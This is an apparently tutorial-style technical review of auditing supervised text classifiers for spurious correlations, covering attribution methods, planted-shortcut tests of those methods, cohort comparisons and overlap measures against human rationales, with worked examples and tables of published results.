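# Using fine-grained explanation audits to detect spurious correlations in supervised text classifiers

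## What the audit looks for and the three kinds of evidence it combines

A text classifier assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). A supervised classifier learns from examples that already carry the correct label, but it can learn to rely on words or habits of style that merely happen to accompany a label instead of the evidence that should determine it. Its score may look excellent either way. In an explanation audit, the auditor looks for this reliance by identifying which words drove individual predictions, checking those words and predictions against independent knowledge of the right answers and the evidence for them, and comparing the classifier's performance on different sets of examples.

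Learning here means adjustment. The classifier contains numbers, its parameters, and a training procedure changes them until the predictions on the training examples match the labels as closely as possible. In the simplest case there is one number per word. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a classifier of this sort, a logistic regression, on sentences from film reviews. It counts how often each word w occurs in the sentence (x_w), multiplies the count by that word's coefficient (θ_w), adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

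P(favourable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ θ_w x_w))

Each occurrence of a word multiplies the odds of a favourable label by e^θ. Wang and Culotta looked at words whose coefficient was at least 1 in absolute value, so a single occurrence changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7 or more. The words with large positive coefficients included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", as one would hope, but also "animated" and "spielberg". Those with large negative coefficients included "boring", "failure" and "seagal", after Steven Seagal, an actor famous for martial-arts films. The coefficient for "seagal" was larger in size than the one for "failure". Many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews, so his name predicts the label, and the training procedure measures only how well the model predicts labels.

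Practitioners usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a random held-back part of the data. This catches a classifier that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on "spielberg", because the held-back reviews come from the same source and the name mostly goes with praise there too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy example in which a network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could use at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location, and test pictures with the same layout cannot reveal which one it uses. It had learned location, and it fell to random guessing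 once the researchers controlled for that. In text, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) argues that near-perfect scores on a fake-news corpus reflect source and topic rather than truth.

### When a correlation is spurious

Wang and Culotta ask whether, all else being equal, one would expect a word to help determine the label. The word "spielberg" fails this test because adding a director's name to a neutral sentence does not make the sentence favourable, whereas adding "enjoyable" does.

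They also approximated the test with data. For each word, they looked for a sentence with a similar context and a different word in its place, then compared the two labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a favourable review, and its match, with "rare" in place of "refreshing", came from an unfavourable one, which suggests that "refreshing" is not spurious. A phrase ending "under the direction of spielberg" matched one ending "under the direction of kevin", and both were favourable, which suggests that "spielberg" is spurious. Good matches do not always exist, and the reference answers came from two human annotators, who agreed on 96% of the words and differed mainly over slang and abbreviations. The film-review words with human labels were all strong predictors, but 90 of the 264 were spurious.

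A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and a label that holds in the data but is not part of what the label means. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds spend their time near water) from those that come from data collection (only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature). It counts both as spurious if the task is to recognise the bird.

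Others define spurious correlations differently. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) calls a correlation a dataset artifact when it appears in the training data but would not appear in an ideal sample of the true task. By that definition, Spielberg's name is not an artifact if his films get better reviews everywhere. In statistics, "spurious" usually just means non-causal, and *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a non-causal correlation can still be stable and useful. The definition by meaning seems better for an audit, because a classifier that relies on Spielberg's name is liable to misread reviews of a bad Spielberg film, even if its training sample was representative.

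Under this definition, the auditor has to decide what the label means before starting. For example, some film reviews contain a rating such as "7/10". Pezeshkpour and colleagues count the rating as an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from free text. Someone who only wanted to sort reviews by verdict would find the rating useful.

### Association in the data and use by the model

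A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained classifier uses to make predictions. A classifier may not use every spurious correlation in its training data. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore distinguish between a correlation that exists in the training data, one that a given model uses, and one that the model used for a particular prediction. Counting words in the training data can show only that the correlation exists.

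*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows that counting how often a pattern occurs with a label can mislead about whether a classifier uses that pattern. Its main test case is natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, a standard collection of such pairs, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with the label "contradiction", which means the odds of that label are 2.86 times as high when the word is present as when it is absent. Ravuru and Srivastava picked ten surface patterns with strong associations and tested them on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models that they had trained as classifiers on MNLI. They removed a pattern from a text while preserving the relation between the sentences, and measured whether the prediction changed. BERT used nine of the ten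 patterns and RoBERTa used six. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's, although both models had learned from the same collection. The pattern that neither model used ("always" or "every" in one sentence, "never" or "no" in the other) had an odds ratio of 10.01, far above that of "never" alone.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) had earlier reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Researchers already knew that a model given only part of the input can often guess the label in such datasets. The paper tested full-input models on examples that partial-input models get wrong, and the full-input models mostly succeeded. It treats a high partial-input score as a warning sign that a model might be ignoring context, but not as proof.

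### Highlights, ground truth and cohorts

Finding out what a classifier uses requires examining the classifier itself. This is easy with logistic regression, because its coefficients can be read directly. A neural network such as BERT has no single number per word, so researchers use an attribution method, which scores each word in a text for its contribution to the prediction. The top-scoring words are called the highlight. Different methods can disagree badly. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four common methods on the same film-review sentence and the same BERT classifier. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest importance, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that names sway the classifier would not know whether this sentence supported or weakened that suspicion.

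Ground truth is whatever the auditor can treat as settled without relying on the classifier's explanation. The most familiar of its three kinds is correct labels, which show which predictions are wrong.

Human rationales are the words a person marks as the evidence for the correct label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets with such markings, including one of 2,000 film reviews. A rationale should contain enough evidence to justify the label, but not necessarily all of it. The original annotators of the film reviews did not always mark everything, so a highlighted word outside their markings could still be good evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive markings for part of the set. Their annotators agreed well but not completely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

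Planted shortcuts are cues that researchers insert into training data so that they know what the classifier relies on. Bastings and colleagues added artificial tokens at random positions in real examples and set each label according to the tokens. To check that classifiers had learned the shortcut, they used test texts where only the tokens determined the label. Classifiers trained on data that included these examples scored at least 99.7%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. A highlight that misses the tokens is therefore wrong, a conclusion that researchers cannot draw from labels or rationales. However, they have this knowledge only about the planted cue, and it provides little direct evidence about the cues a classifier picked up by itself.

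The third source of evidence is the cohort, a set of examples that share a property, such as containing a cue and having a given label. The most informative cohort for a suspected shortcut is the counterexample cohort, which contains examples that have the cue but not the label it suggests, such as unfavourable reviews that mention Spielberg. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) show what to look for. They planted one actor's name in favourable film reviews and another's in unfavourable ones, in about 0.3% of the training set, and trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the reviews. Then they put each name into test reviews of both kinds.

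| Accuracy (%) | Name planted in favourable reviews | Original name | Name planted in unfavourable reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable test reviews | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Unfavourable test reviews | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

Accuracy in the counterexample cohorts drops by 30 points for favourable reviews and 36 points for unfavourable ones. A random sample of the planted data would have hidden this drop, because each name would appear only with its own label, where the shortcut raises accuracy.

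### Where each source falls short

Highlights can be plausible without being faithful, a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to keep clear in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier used, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the more plausible highlights coincide with correct answers, but the highlights reflect nothing about how the classifier works. People also can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation.

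Plausibility misleads an auditor who is looking for shortcuts, because a faithful highlight on "spielberg" looks like a mistake and an unfaithful one on "enjoyable" looks fine, so the auditor moves on. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can obscure spurious correlations in this way, and it treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful and prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, which seems the right question for an auditor too.

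Attribution methods can flag a shortcut that a model hasn't learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of pictures: one with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with the watermark on half of each, and one with no watermark. The networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark, and their score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it was uninformative. But all five attribution methods marked the watermark as important for all the networks, including those trained without it. An auditor relying on these methods would have reported the shortcut in every network. Because the sharp edges of a watermark have no obvious counterpart in a sentence, this result is a reason to test the methods on text, not evidence that they fail there.

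Even faithful highlights do not show that "enjoyable" is legitimate evidence for the label and "spielberg" is not, because the classifier uses both. That judgement depends on what the label means, and human rationales supply it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) recommends comparing a model's behaviour with human rationales to uncover over-simple patterns, such as classifiers that should recognise arguments but rely on the vocabulary of the topic. However, annotators who mark rationales are describing the text, not the classifier. DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement between a model's highlights and human rationales measures plausibility and does not establish what the model relied on.

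Cohort error rates have the opposite weakness. They concern the classifier's real behaviour, but they do not identify the feature behind it. Eshuijs and colleagues could blame the name because each test review appeared in three versions that differed only in the name. An auditor with ordinary data has to compare different reviews. Unfavourable reviews of Spielberg films might be full of praise for his earlier work, and a classifier that ignored his name altogether could stumble on them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the cohort comparison only as a screen, and edit the texts of the cues that pass it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues likewise start from highlights, pool the words that turn up disproportionately often, and finish by altering texts. Combined, the order is:

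1. Produce highlights, with a method that has proved able to find planted shortcuts in a similar classifier.
2. Compare them with human rationales and list the recurring words that people would not accept as evidence.
3. For each suspected cue, compare accuracy across cohorts, above all in the counterexample cohort, and count the examples in each.
4. Make counterfactual edits, small changes that remove or add the cue and leave the correct label unchanged, and measure whether the prediction moves.

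## Producing highlights and checking that they find shortcuts

Five attribution methods are commonly used to produce highlights: gradient norm, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. They define importance differently, so they can disagree about the same text even when each works as designed.

### How the methods score a word

A neural classifier first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a list of numbers called its embedding. Let x_i be the embedding of word i, and let f be the logit, the raw score that the classifier gives a label before turning it into a probability. Gradient norm, gradient times input and integrated gradients all start from the gradient ∇_i f, which lists how fast f changes as each number in x_i changes.

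The gradient norm is the length of that list, treated as a vector:

s_i = ‖∇_i f‖ = √( Σ_j (∂f/∂x_ij)² )

This version is the L2 norm. The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead. Neither can be negative, so the score measures how sensitive the classifier is to a word but not which label the word makes more likely.

Gradient times input keeps the sign:

s_i = ∇_i f · x_i = Σ_j (∂f/∂x_ij) x_ij

It estimates how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that f changes at a constant rate. In a neural network, the rate usually varies. Once a classifier assigns a label a probability near 1, the gradient can be close to zero even for the word that caused the prediction.

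Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient at m points between the real input x and a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information:

s_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1…m} ∇_i f( b + (k/m)(x − b) )

The user has to choose the baseline. It may be all zeros, or the embedding of a special token that the model uses for masked words or for padding.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a linear model to the results. Let z_i be 1 if word i is still in the copy and 0 if it is gone. LIME then looks for the weights w that minimise

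Σ_z π(z) · ( f(z) − w_0 − Σ_i w_i z_i )²

where π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weight w_i is the score of word i.

SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) also removes words, but it combines the results with a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. If v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in the set S remain, and N is the set of all n words, the score is

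φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The SHAP score for word i is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words back one at a time. The scores add up to the difference between the output on the full text and the output on an empty one. A text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so in practice SHAP estimates the average.

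### A worked example

Suppose a logistic regression like Wang and Culotta's has invented coefficients of −1.5 for "boring", +2 for "spielberg" and 0 for everything else. For the text "a boring, boring film by spielberg", the logit for a favourable review is 2 × (−1.5) + 1 × 2 = −1, a probability of 0.27. The inputs are word counts, so the logit's gradient for each word is that word's coefficient.

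| Method | "boring" | "spielberg" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gradient times input | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| LIME on the logit | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| SHAP on the logit | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| SHAP on the probability | −0.53 | +0.30 |

Integrated gradients matches gradient times input because the gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere. LIME matches them if it removes both copies of "boring" together, because a linear model then fits the linear classifier perfectly. SHAP on the logit matches them because adding a word changes the logit by the same amount whatever else is in the text.

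That last point doesn't hold for probabilities. Adding "spielberg" to an empty text raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, a gain of 0.38, but adding it to a text that contains "boring" twice raises it from 0.05 to 0.27, a gain of 0.22. SHAP averages the two gains and gets 0.30.

The gradient norm ranks "spielberg" first, because one more mention of the director would change the logit more than one more "boring" would. All the other methods rank "boring" first, because it contributes more to this prediction. An auditor who kept only the top word would find the shortcut only with the gradient norm. None of these rankings is wrong, but in a neural network, where the gradient changes from point to point, it is hard to tell from the formulas which method will expose a shortcut.

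### Planting a shortcut to test the methods

The alternative is to test the methods on a classifier whose shortcut is already known. The standard protocol for this comes from Bastings and colleagues.

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut, using artificial tokens that never occur in the original data:

- Single token: the token #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token also appears in the text.
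- Ordered pair: both tokens appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token types imitate shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" on its own, or the same words in another order, would say nothing about the verdict. The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut and decide how to write it into the text.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the tokens at random positions, set the labels by the rule, and add the copies to the training data. Build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
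3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Verify that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Have each attribution method rank the words of the test texts.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

The added copies made the training sets 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted single tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

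Step 4 uses the two scores given earlier. Models trained on the mixed data scored 99.7% or more, which shows that they learned the rule and apply it to new texts. Those trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts reveals the label. This step matters because a model may ignore a cue that predicts the label well, as BERT and RoBERTa did with the pattern whose odds ratio was 10 in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so a routine evaluation would not have revealed the shortcut.

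Bastings and colleagues scored the rankings in two ways. Precision at k is the share of the top k words that are planted tokens, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

p@k = (1/|D|) Σ_{x ∈ D} |top_k(x) ∩ planted(x)| / k

Here D is the set of test texts. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other fortieth, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 40. The best possible rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

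### What the test found

The researchers planted each type of shortcut in three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST2), full reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. The table gives the range of precision across the three datasets when integrated gradients uses the masked-word or unknown-word baseline and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

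| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
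| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.71–0.81 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

How well a method works on one architecture is poor evidence of how well it will work on another. For BERT, the gradient norm did much better than gradient times input in every comparison. For the LSTM, gradient times input did better in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, tied in one and did worse in one. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer unchanged, but they did not test this.

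A method that finds one-word shortcuts can still miss pairs. In long reviews, gradient times input found every planted token when the LSTM's shortcut was a single token, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut was a pair. Mean rank can also be poor when precision is fairly high. For BERT, on pairs in long reviews, LIME had a precision of 0.77 but a mean rank of 97. It ranked both tokens at the top in more than half of the texts, but in the others it ranked at least one so low that an auditor would never have reached it.

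Settings that a user might leave at their defaults mattered as much as the choice of method. LIME's precision for a single token in the BERT toxic-comment classifier rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies per text to 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. Replacing words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than deleting them.

For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline mattered far more than the number of steps. On ordered pairs in short reviews, BERT's precision was 0.71 with the masked-word baseline, 0.31 with zeros and 0.14 with the padding token, while increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 changed almost nothing. With the zero baseline, the results matched those of plain gradient times input.

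Gradients can also fail to find a shortcut because of how they are summarised. Averaging a gradient's components instead of taking its length lowers precision for BERT from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used such averages when they found that attribution methods located a planted word in only 12–13% of cases, and Bastings and colleagues blame the averaging for that result. A report that gradients failed to find a shortcut is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the exact configuration.

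All these figures come from one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and one training run per setting, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. Highlights also change during training. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) added a label-revealing token to 80% of the training examples for two small language models. The share of gradient-times-input scores that fell on this token, measured after each of five passes through the data, peaked around the third. The experiment was small, with three runs per setting and a method that did badly on BERT, but it suggests testing the same checkpoint one intends to audit.

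Bastings and colleagues did not include SHAP, a gap that *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) partly fills. For a BERT classifier and 100 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, SHAP gave the planted words larger values than other words, in the direction expected from the training data. The values shrank as the researchers weakened the link between word and label. However, these values are averages over words, and a planted word can have a high average without ranking first in most texts.

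### Preferences that have nothing to do with the label

An attribution method might also favour certain words or positions regardless of what the classifier has learned. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this by generating sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and labelling them at random. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, ten times each on these sequences and recorded the token that each of six attribution methods scored highest. Because the labels were random, the classifiers performed at chance, and the top token should have been equally likely to appear at any position.

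On the strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient applied to ModernBERT strongly favoured the first token. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method's distribution of choices over positions was from an even one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The plain gradient scored 0.66 and LIME 0.07. Integrated gradients spread its choices more evenly over positions but preferred full stops to commas. The patterns varied with the model and the random seed, but methods also differed on the same trained model, so the model cannot be the only source of these patterns. Two common deletion scores for faithfulness were near zero for every method and did not reveal these preferences.

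The same researchers found much weaker position preferences in a second experiment on real English, where the classifier recognised statements about causes almost perfectly. They joined three sentences into one text and used all six orders, so that a method with no position preference would highlight each position equally often. BERT's highlights still leaned towards the last sentence. A strong signal seems to mostly outweigh a method's position preference. That would also explain how the gradient norm could do so well on Bastings and colleagues' planted tokens when the plain gradient had the strongest position preference in the random data.

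The danger is greater for weak cues and for texts with no clear evidence. In the causal-statement task, LIME mostly highlighted verbs such as "influence" for BERT, while integrated gradients on ModernBERT also highlighted punctuation and topic words such as "temperature" and "regime". An auditor could easily read "temperature" as a shortcut. An auditor can guard against this by running the same method on a classifier trained with shuffled labels and distrusting any word that repeatedly ranks at the top there too.

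### Actor names in film reviews

The artificial tokens in Bastings and colleagues' protocol are unusually easy to find, since they predict the label perfectly and look like nothing else in the text. The actor-name experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues is closer to what an auditor would face. They took IMDB reviews, used software to find actors' names, cut each review to two sentences, and replaced names with others of the same gender. The training set had 24,862 reviews and the test set about 10,000. In one training run, Morgan Freeman's name was paired with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones. The other runs used three more pairs of actors.

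Planting names in 72 training reviews, or 0.3%, caused the earlier drops of 30 and 36 points (33 on average) when the names appeared in reviews of the opposite kind. At 1%, the classifier got nearly all such reviews wrong. An imperfect cue can also lower accuracy, which dropped by 4 points when a name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and only 80% of those had the matching label.

Results varied widely around these averages. At 0.3%, the drop for unfavourable reviews ranged from 24 to 51 points depending on the pair of actors. At 0.1%, two of the four classifiers lost about 15 points and the other two lost less than one. Planting a rare cue therefore does not guarantee that the classifier will learn it, and if it doesn't, a highlight that misses the cue is not in error.

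Eshuijs and colleagues also searched their GPT-2 classifier for the components responsible for the shortcut. They ran each review twice, once with the planted name and once with a neutral name of the same length. They then transferred one component's output from the second run into the first and measured how much the prediction changed. Most of the effect came from a few attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads are components that copy information from one word's position to another's. These heads attended to the planted name and pushed the prediction towards its label, using information that earlier layers had attached to the name.

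Transferring just this pathway from a review with the planted name to one with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the accuracy drop in favourable reviews. Switching the heads off cut the average drop from 30 points to 6.

From this the researchers built a new attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution. It selects the set H of heads whose output most favours one label over the other, and scores word i as

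HTA_i = Σ_{(l,h) ∈ H} A_i^{l,h} · LD( x_i^{l−1} W^{l,h} )

A_i is how strongly head h in layer l attends to word i from the position where the model makes its prediction. The vector x_i^{l−1} is the model's internal representation of the word as it enters that layer, and the matrix W describes what the head would copy from it. LD is how much the copied information would change the difference between the two labels' scores. A word gets a high score if a head both attends to it and copies label information from it.

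Eshuijs and colleagues put either the planted name or a random one into 1,000 favourable reviews and checked how well each method's scores separated the two. Head-based Token Attribution and LIME did better than integrated gradients. Head-based Token Attribution, the new method, left a wider gap between the scores of planted and random names, which helps an auditor who has to choose a cut-off without knowing which words are shortcuts. It also needs only one pass through the model, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

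On reviews without planted names, it also gave a high score to the "10" in "4/10", a natural shortcut to which LIME and integrated gradients gave little weight. But the comparison left out the gradient norm, which was the best method for BERT, and covered only names in one small model. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that their method may highlight the full stop at the end of a sentence if the model gathers the whole sentence's meaning there.

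### Larger language models

The gradient norm's success on BERT does not seem to extend to newer models. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on choosing between a singular and a plural verb, where a highlight was expected to find the verb's subject. For cases where the model chose correctly, the table shows how often at least one of the two top-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

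| Method (%) | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

On the two Llama models, which have about one and three billion parameters, the gradient norm was barely better than guessing. Layer-wise relevance propagation did far better. It starts from the model's output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this until it reaches the words:

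R_i = Σ_j ( z_i w_ij / z_j ) R_j

R is a unit's share of the score, z_i is the output of unit i, w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j, and z_j is the total that unit j receives. In the Spielberg example, this again gives −3 and +2. The basic version treats the strength of attention between words as fixed. AttnLRP, a 2024 variant, also passes shares back through the calculation of attention. It scored highest on both Llama models, while a related method, ALTI-Logit, scored highest on GPT-2 with 86.7%. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between model families.

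Grammar is a weaker ground truth than a planted shortcut. A model could pick the right verb from some other word, such as "these", and a highlight on that word would count as a mistake even if it were faithful. But this seems unlikely to explain a fall from 77.5% to near chance.

Results for larger models are no more encouraging. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, blanked out words in texts given to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Most attribution methods beat random scores only in tests that kept more than half the words. Neither study planted a shortcut, which gives an auditor of a large model even more reason to plant one.

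### Choosing a method for an audit

The auditor should plant a cue that resembles the one they are worried about, such as a name that is rare in the data for directors' names, or a phrase whose words mean nothing separately for numerical ratings. The planted cue should also be about as frequent and as reliable as the real one might be, since a method that finds an obvious token may miss a weaker one.

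The auditor next retrains the same architecture several times, with the same settings but different random seeds. The auditor also trains a second set of models on data where the cue appears equally often with every label. Before looking at any highlights, the auditor checks that the first set follows the cue on texts where nothing else predicts the label, and that the second set does not. If the first set does not follow the cue, the cue needs to appear more often in that set's training data.

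Each candidate method, in each configuration, then ranks the words of held-back texts that contain the cue. The auditor should keep the method that most often ranks the cue first in models that use it, and does not do so in models that have no reason to use it. Without the second condition, the auditor might choose a method that flags any unusual word, much as the methods in Clark and colleagues' study flagged watermarks in networks that had never learned to use them. For a cue of several words, the auditor should use mean rank to choose between methods with similar precision, because it shows whether the whole phrase would appear in a short highlight.

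The auditor can then run the chosen method on the original classifier with the same settings. If no method passes, highlights are unlikely to reveal that kind of cue in that classifier, and comparing cohorts is a better use of the auditor's time.

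## Comparing highlights with the evidence people mark

When an explanation highlights "spielberg" in a review, the auditor still has to decide whether the word is evidence for the label. Doing this for ten thousand reviews takes weeks. If people first mark the evidence in a sample of texts, a program can compare the highlights with their markings and flag the suspicious predictions.

### How people mark evidence

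How much evidence people mark depends on what the auditor asks for. When DeYoung and colleagues asked annotators to mark all the evidence in film reviews, they marked 19% of the text, compared with about 7% in the original markings. In reports of medical trials, the share rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. An auditor should ask for all the evidence, so that highlights on valid evidence aren't mistaken for shortcuts.

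Most collections give annotators the official label and ask them to justify it. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) let annotators choose their own label, because people are often wrong about the reasons for someone else's choice. For one task, it asked them to mark each word whose removal would make them less confident in their answer. That wording suits an audit because deletion tests measure the same drop in a classifier's confidence.

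Having people mark evidence is affordable for a sample but not for a whole training set. DeYoung and colleagues paid annotators $8.50 an hour, and a film review took about five minutes, so having two annotators mark 200 reviews would cost just under $300. Medical professionals took 31 minutes and cost $13 per trial report.

Some labels have no evidence for people to mark. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) examined Wikipedia comments in which annotators had marked personal attacks. A comment without an attack usually has an empty rationale, so the classifier's highlights cannot overlap with it. For such a task, comparing highlights with rationales can expose a cue that pushes the classifier towards "attack" but not one that pushes it towards "no attack".

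### Cutting scores into a highlight

To compare attribution scores with a rationale, the auditor has to cut the ranking somewhere, and researchers do this in several ways:

- Keep a fixed number of words. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, kept the top five words of each social media post because their annotators had marked between five and six on average.
- Keep a fixed share of the text. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues multiplied each sentence's length by the average share that people marked, which was around 30%.
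- Keep every word whose score is well above average, for example by one standard deviation.
- Add words from the top of the ranking until the classifier can make its original prediction, with a chosen confidence such as 85%, from those words alone.

Highlighting a fixed number of words is the simplest choice, but it makes the comparison unfair when rationales are long. A five-word highlight can cover at most a quarter of a 20-word rationale, even if all five words are in it.

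### Three measures of overlap

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compare the two sets with three measures. Let G be the words that people marked and S the words in the highlight:

Ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

Saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Intersection over union = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

Ground truth coverage is the share of the marked evidence that the highlight includes. Saliency coverage is the share of the highlight that people marked as evidence. Intersection over union is 1 only if the highlight and the marked evidence are identical. It never exceeds either of the other measures, because the union is at least as large as each set.

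An invented film review reads, "This new animated film by Spielberg is funny, warm, moving and beautifully acted." An annotator marks "funny", "warm", "moving" and "beautifully". The classifier correctly labels the review favourable, and its top five words, in order, are "spielberg", "animated", "funny", "film" and "new". Only "funny" is in both sets. Ground truth coverage is 1/4 = 0.25, saliency coverage is 1/5 = 0.20, and intersection over union is 1/(4 + 5 − 1) = 0.125.

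Now suppose that the other three marked words rank sixth, seventh and eighth. The scores depend heavily on the cut:

| Words kept | Shared words | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 13 (all) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

If the evidence ranks highest, keeping fewer of the top-ranked words raises saliency coverage. In this review, keeping the top two words instead of the top eight lowers it to zero, because "spielberg" and "animated" outrank all the evidence. An auditor can therefore learn more from several cutoffs than from any single one. Boggust and colleagues advise comparing scores only when they use the same attribution method and the same cutoff method.

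DeYoung and colleagues also use a measure that needs no cutoff, the area under the precision-recall curve. One common way to calculate it is to go down the ranking, find the share of words so far that are marked each time a marked word appears, and average those shares. Here the shares are 1/3, 2/6, 3/7 and 4/8, and their average is 0.40. A random ranking would score roughly 0.31, the share of the text that is marked.

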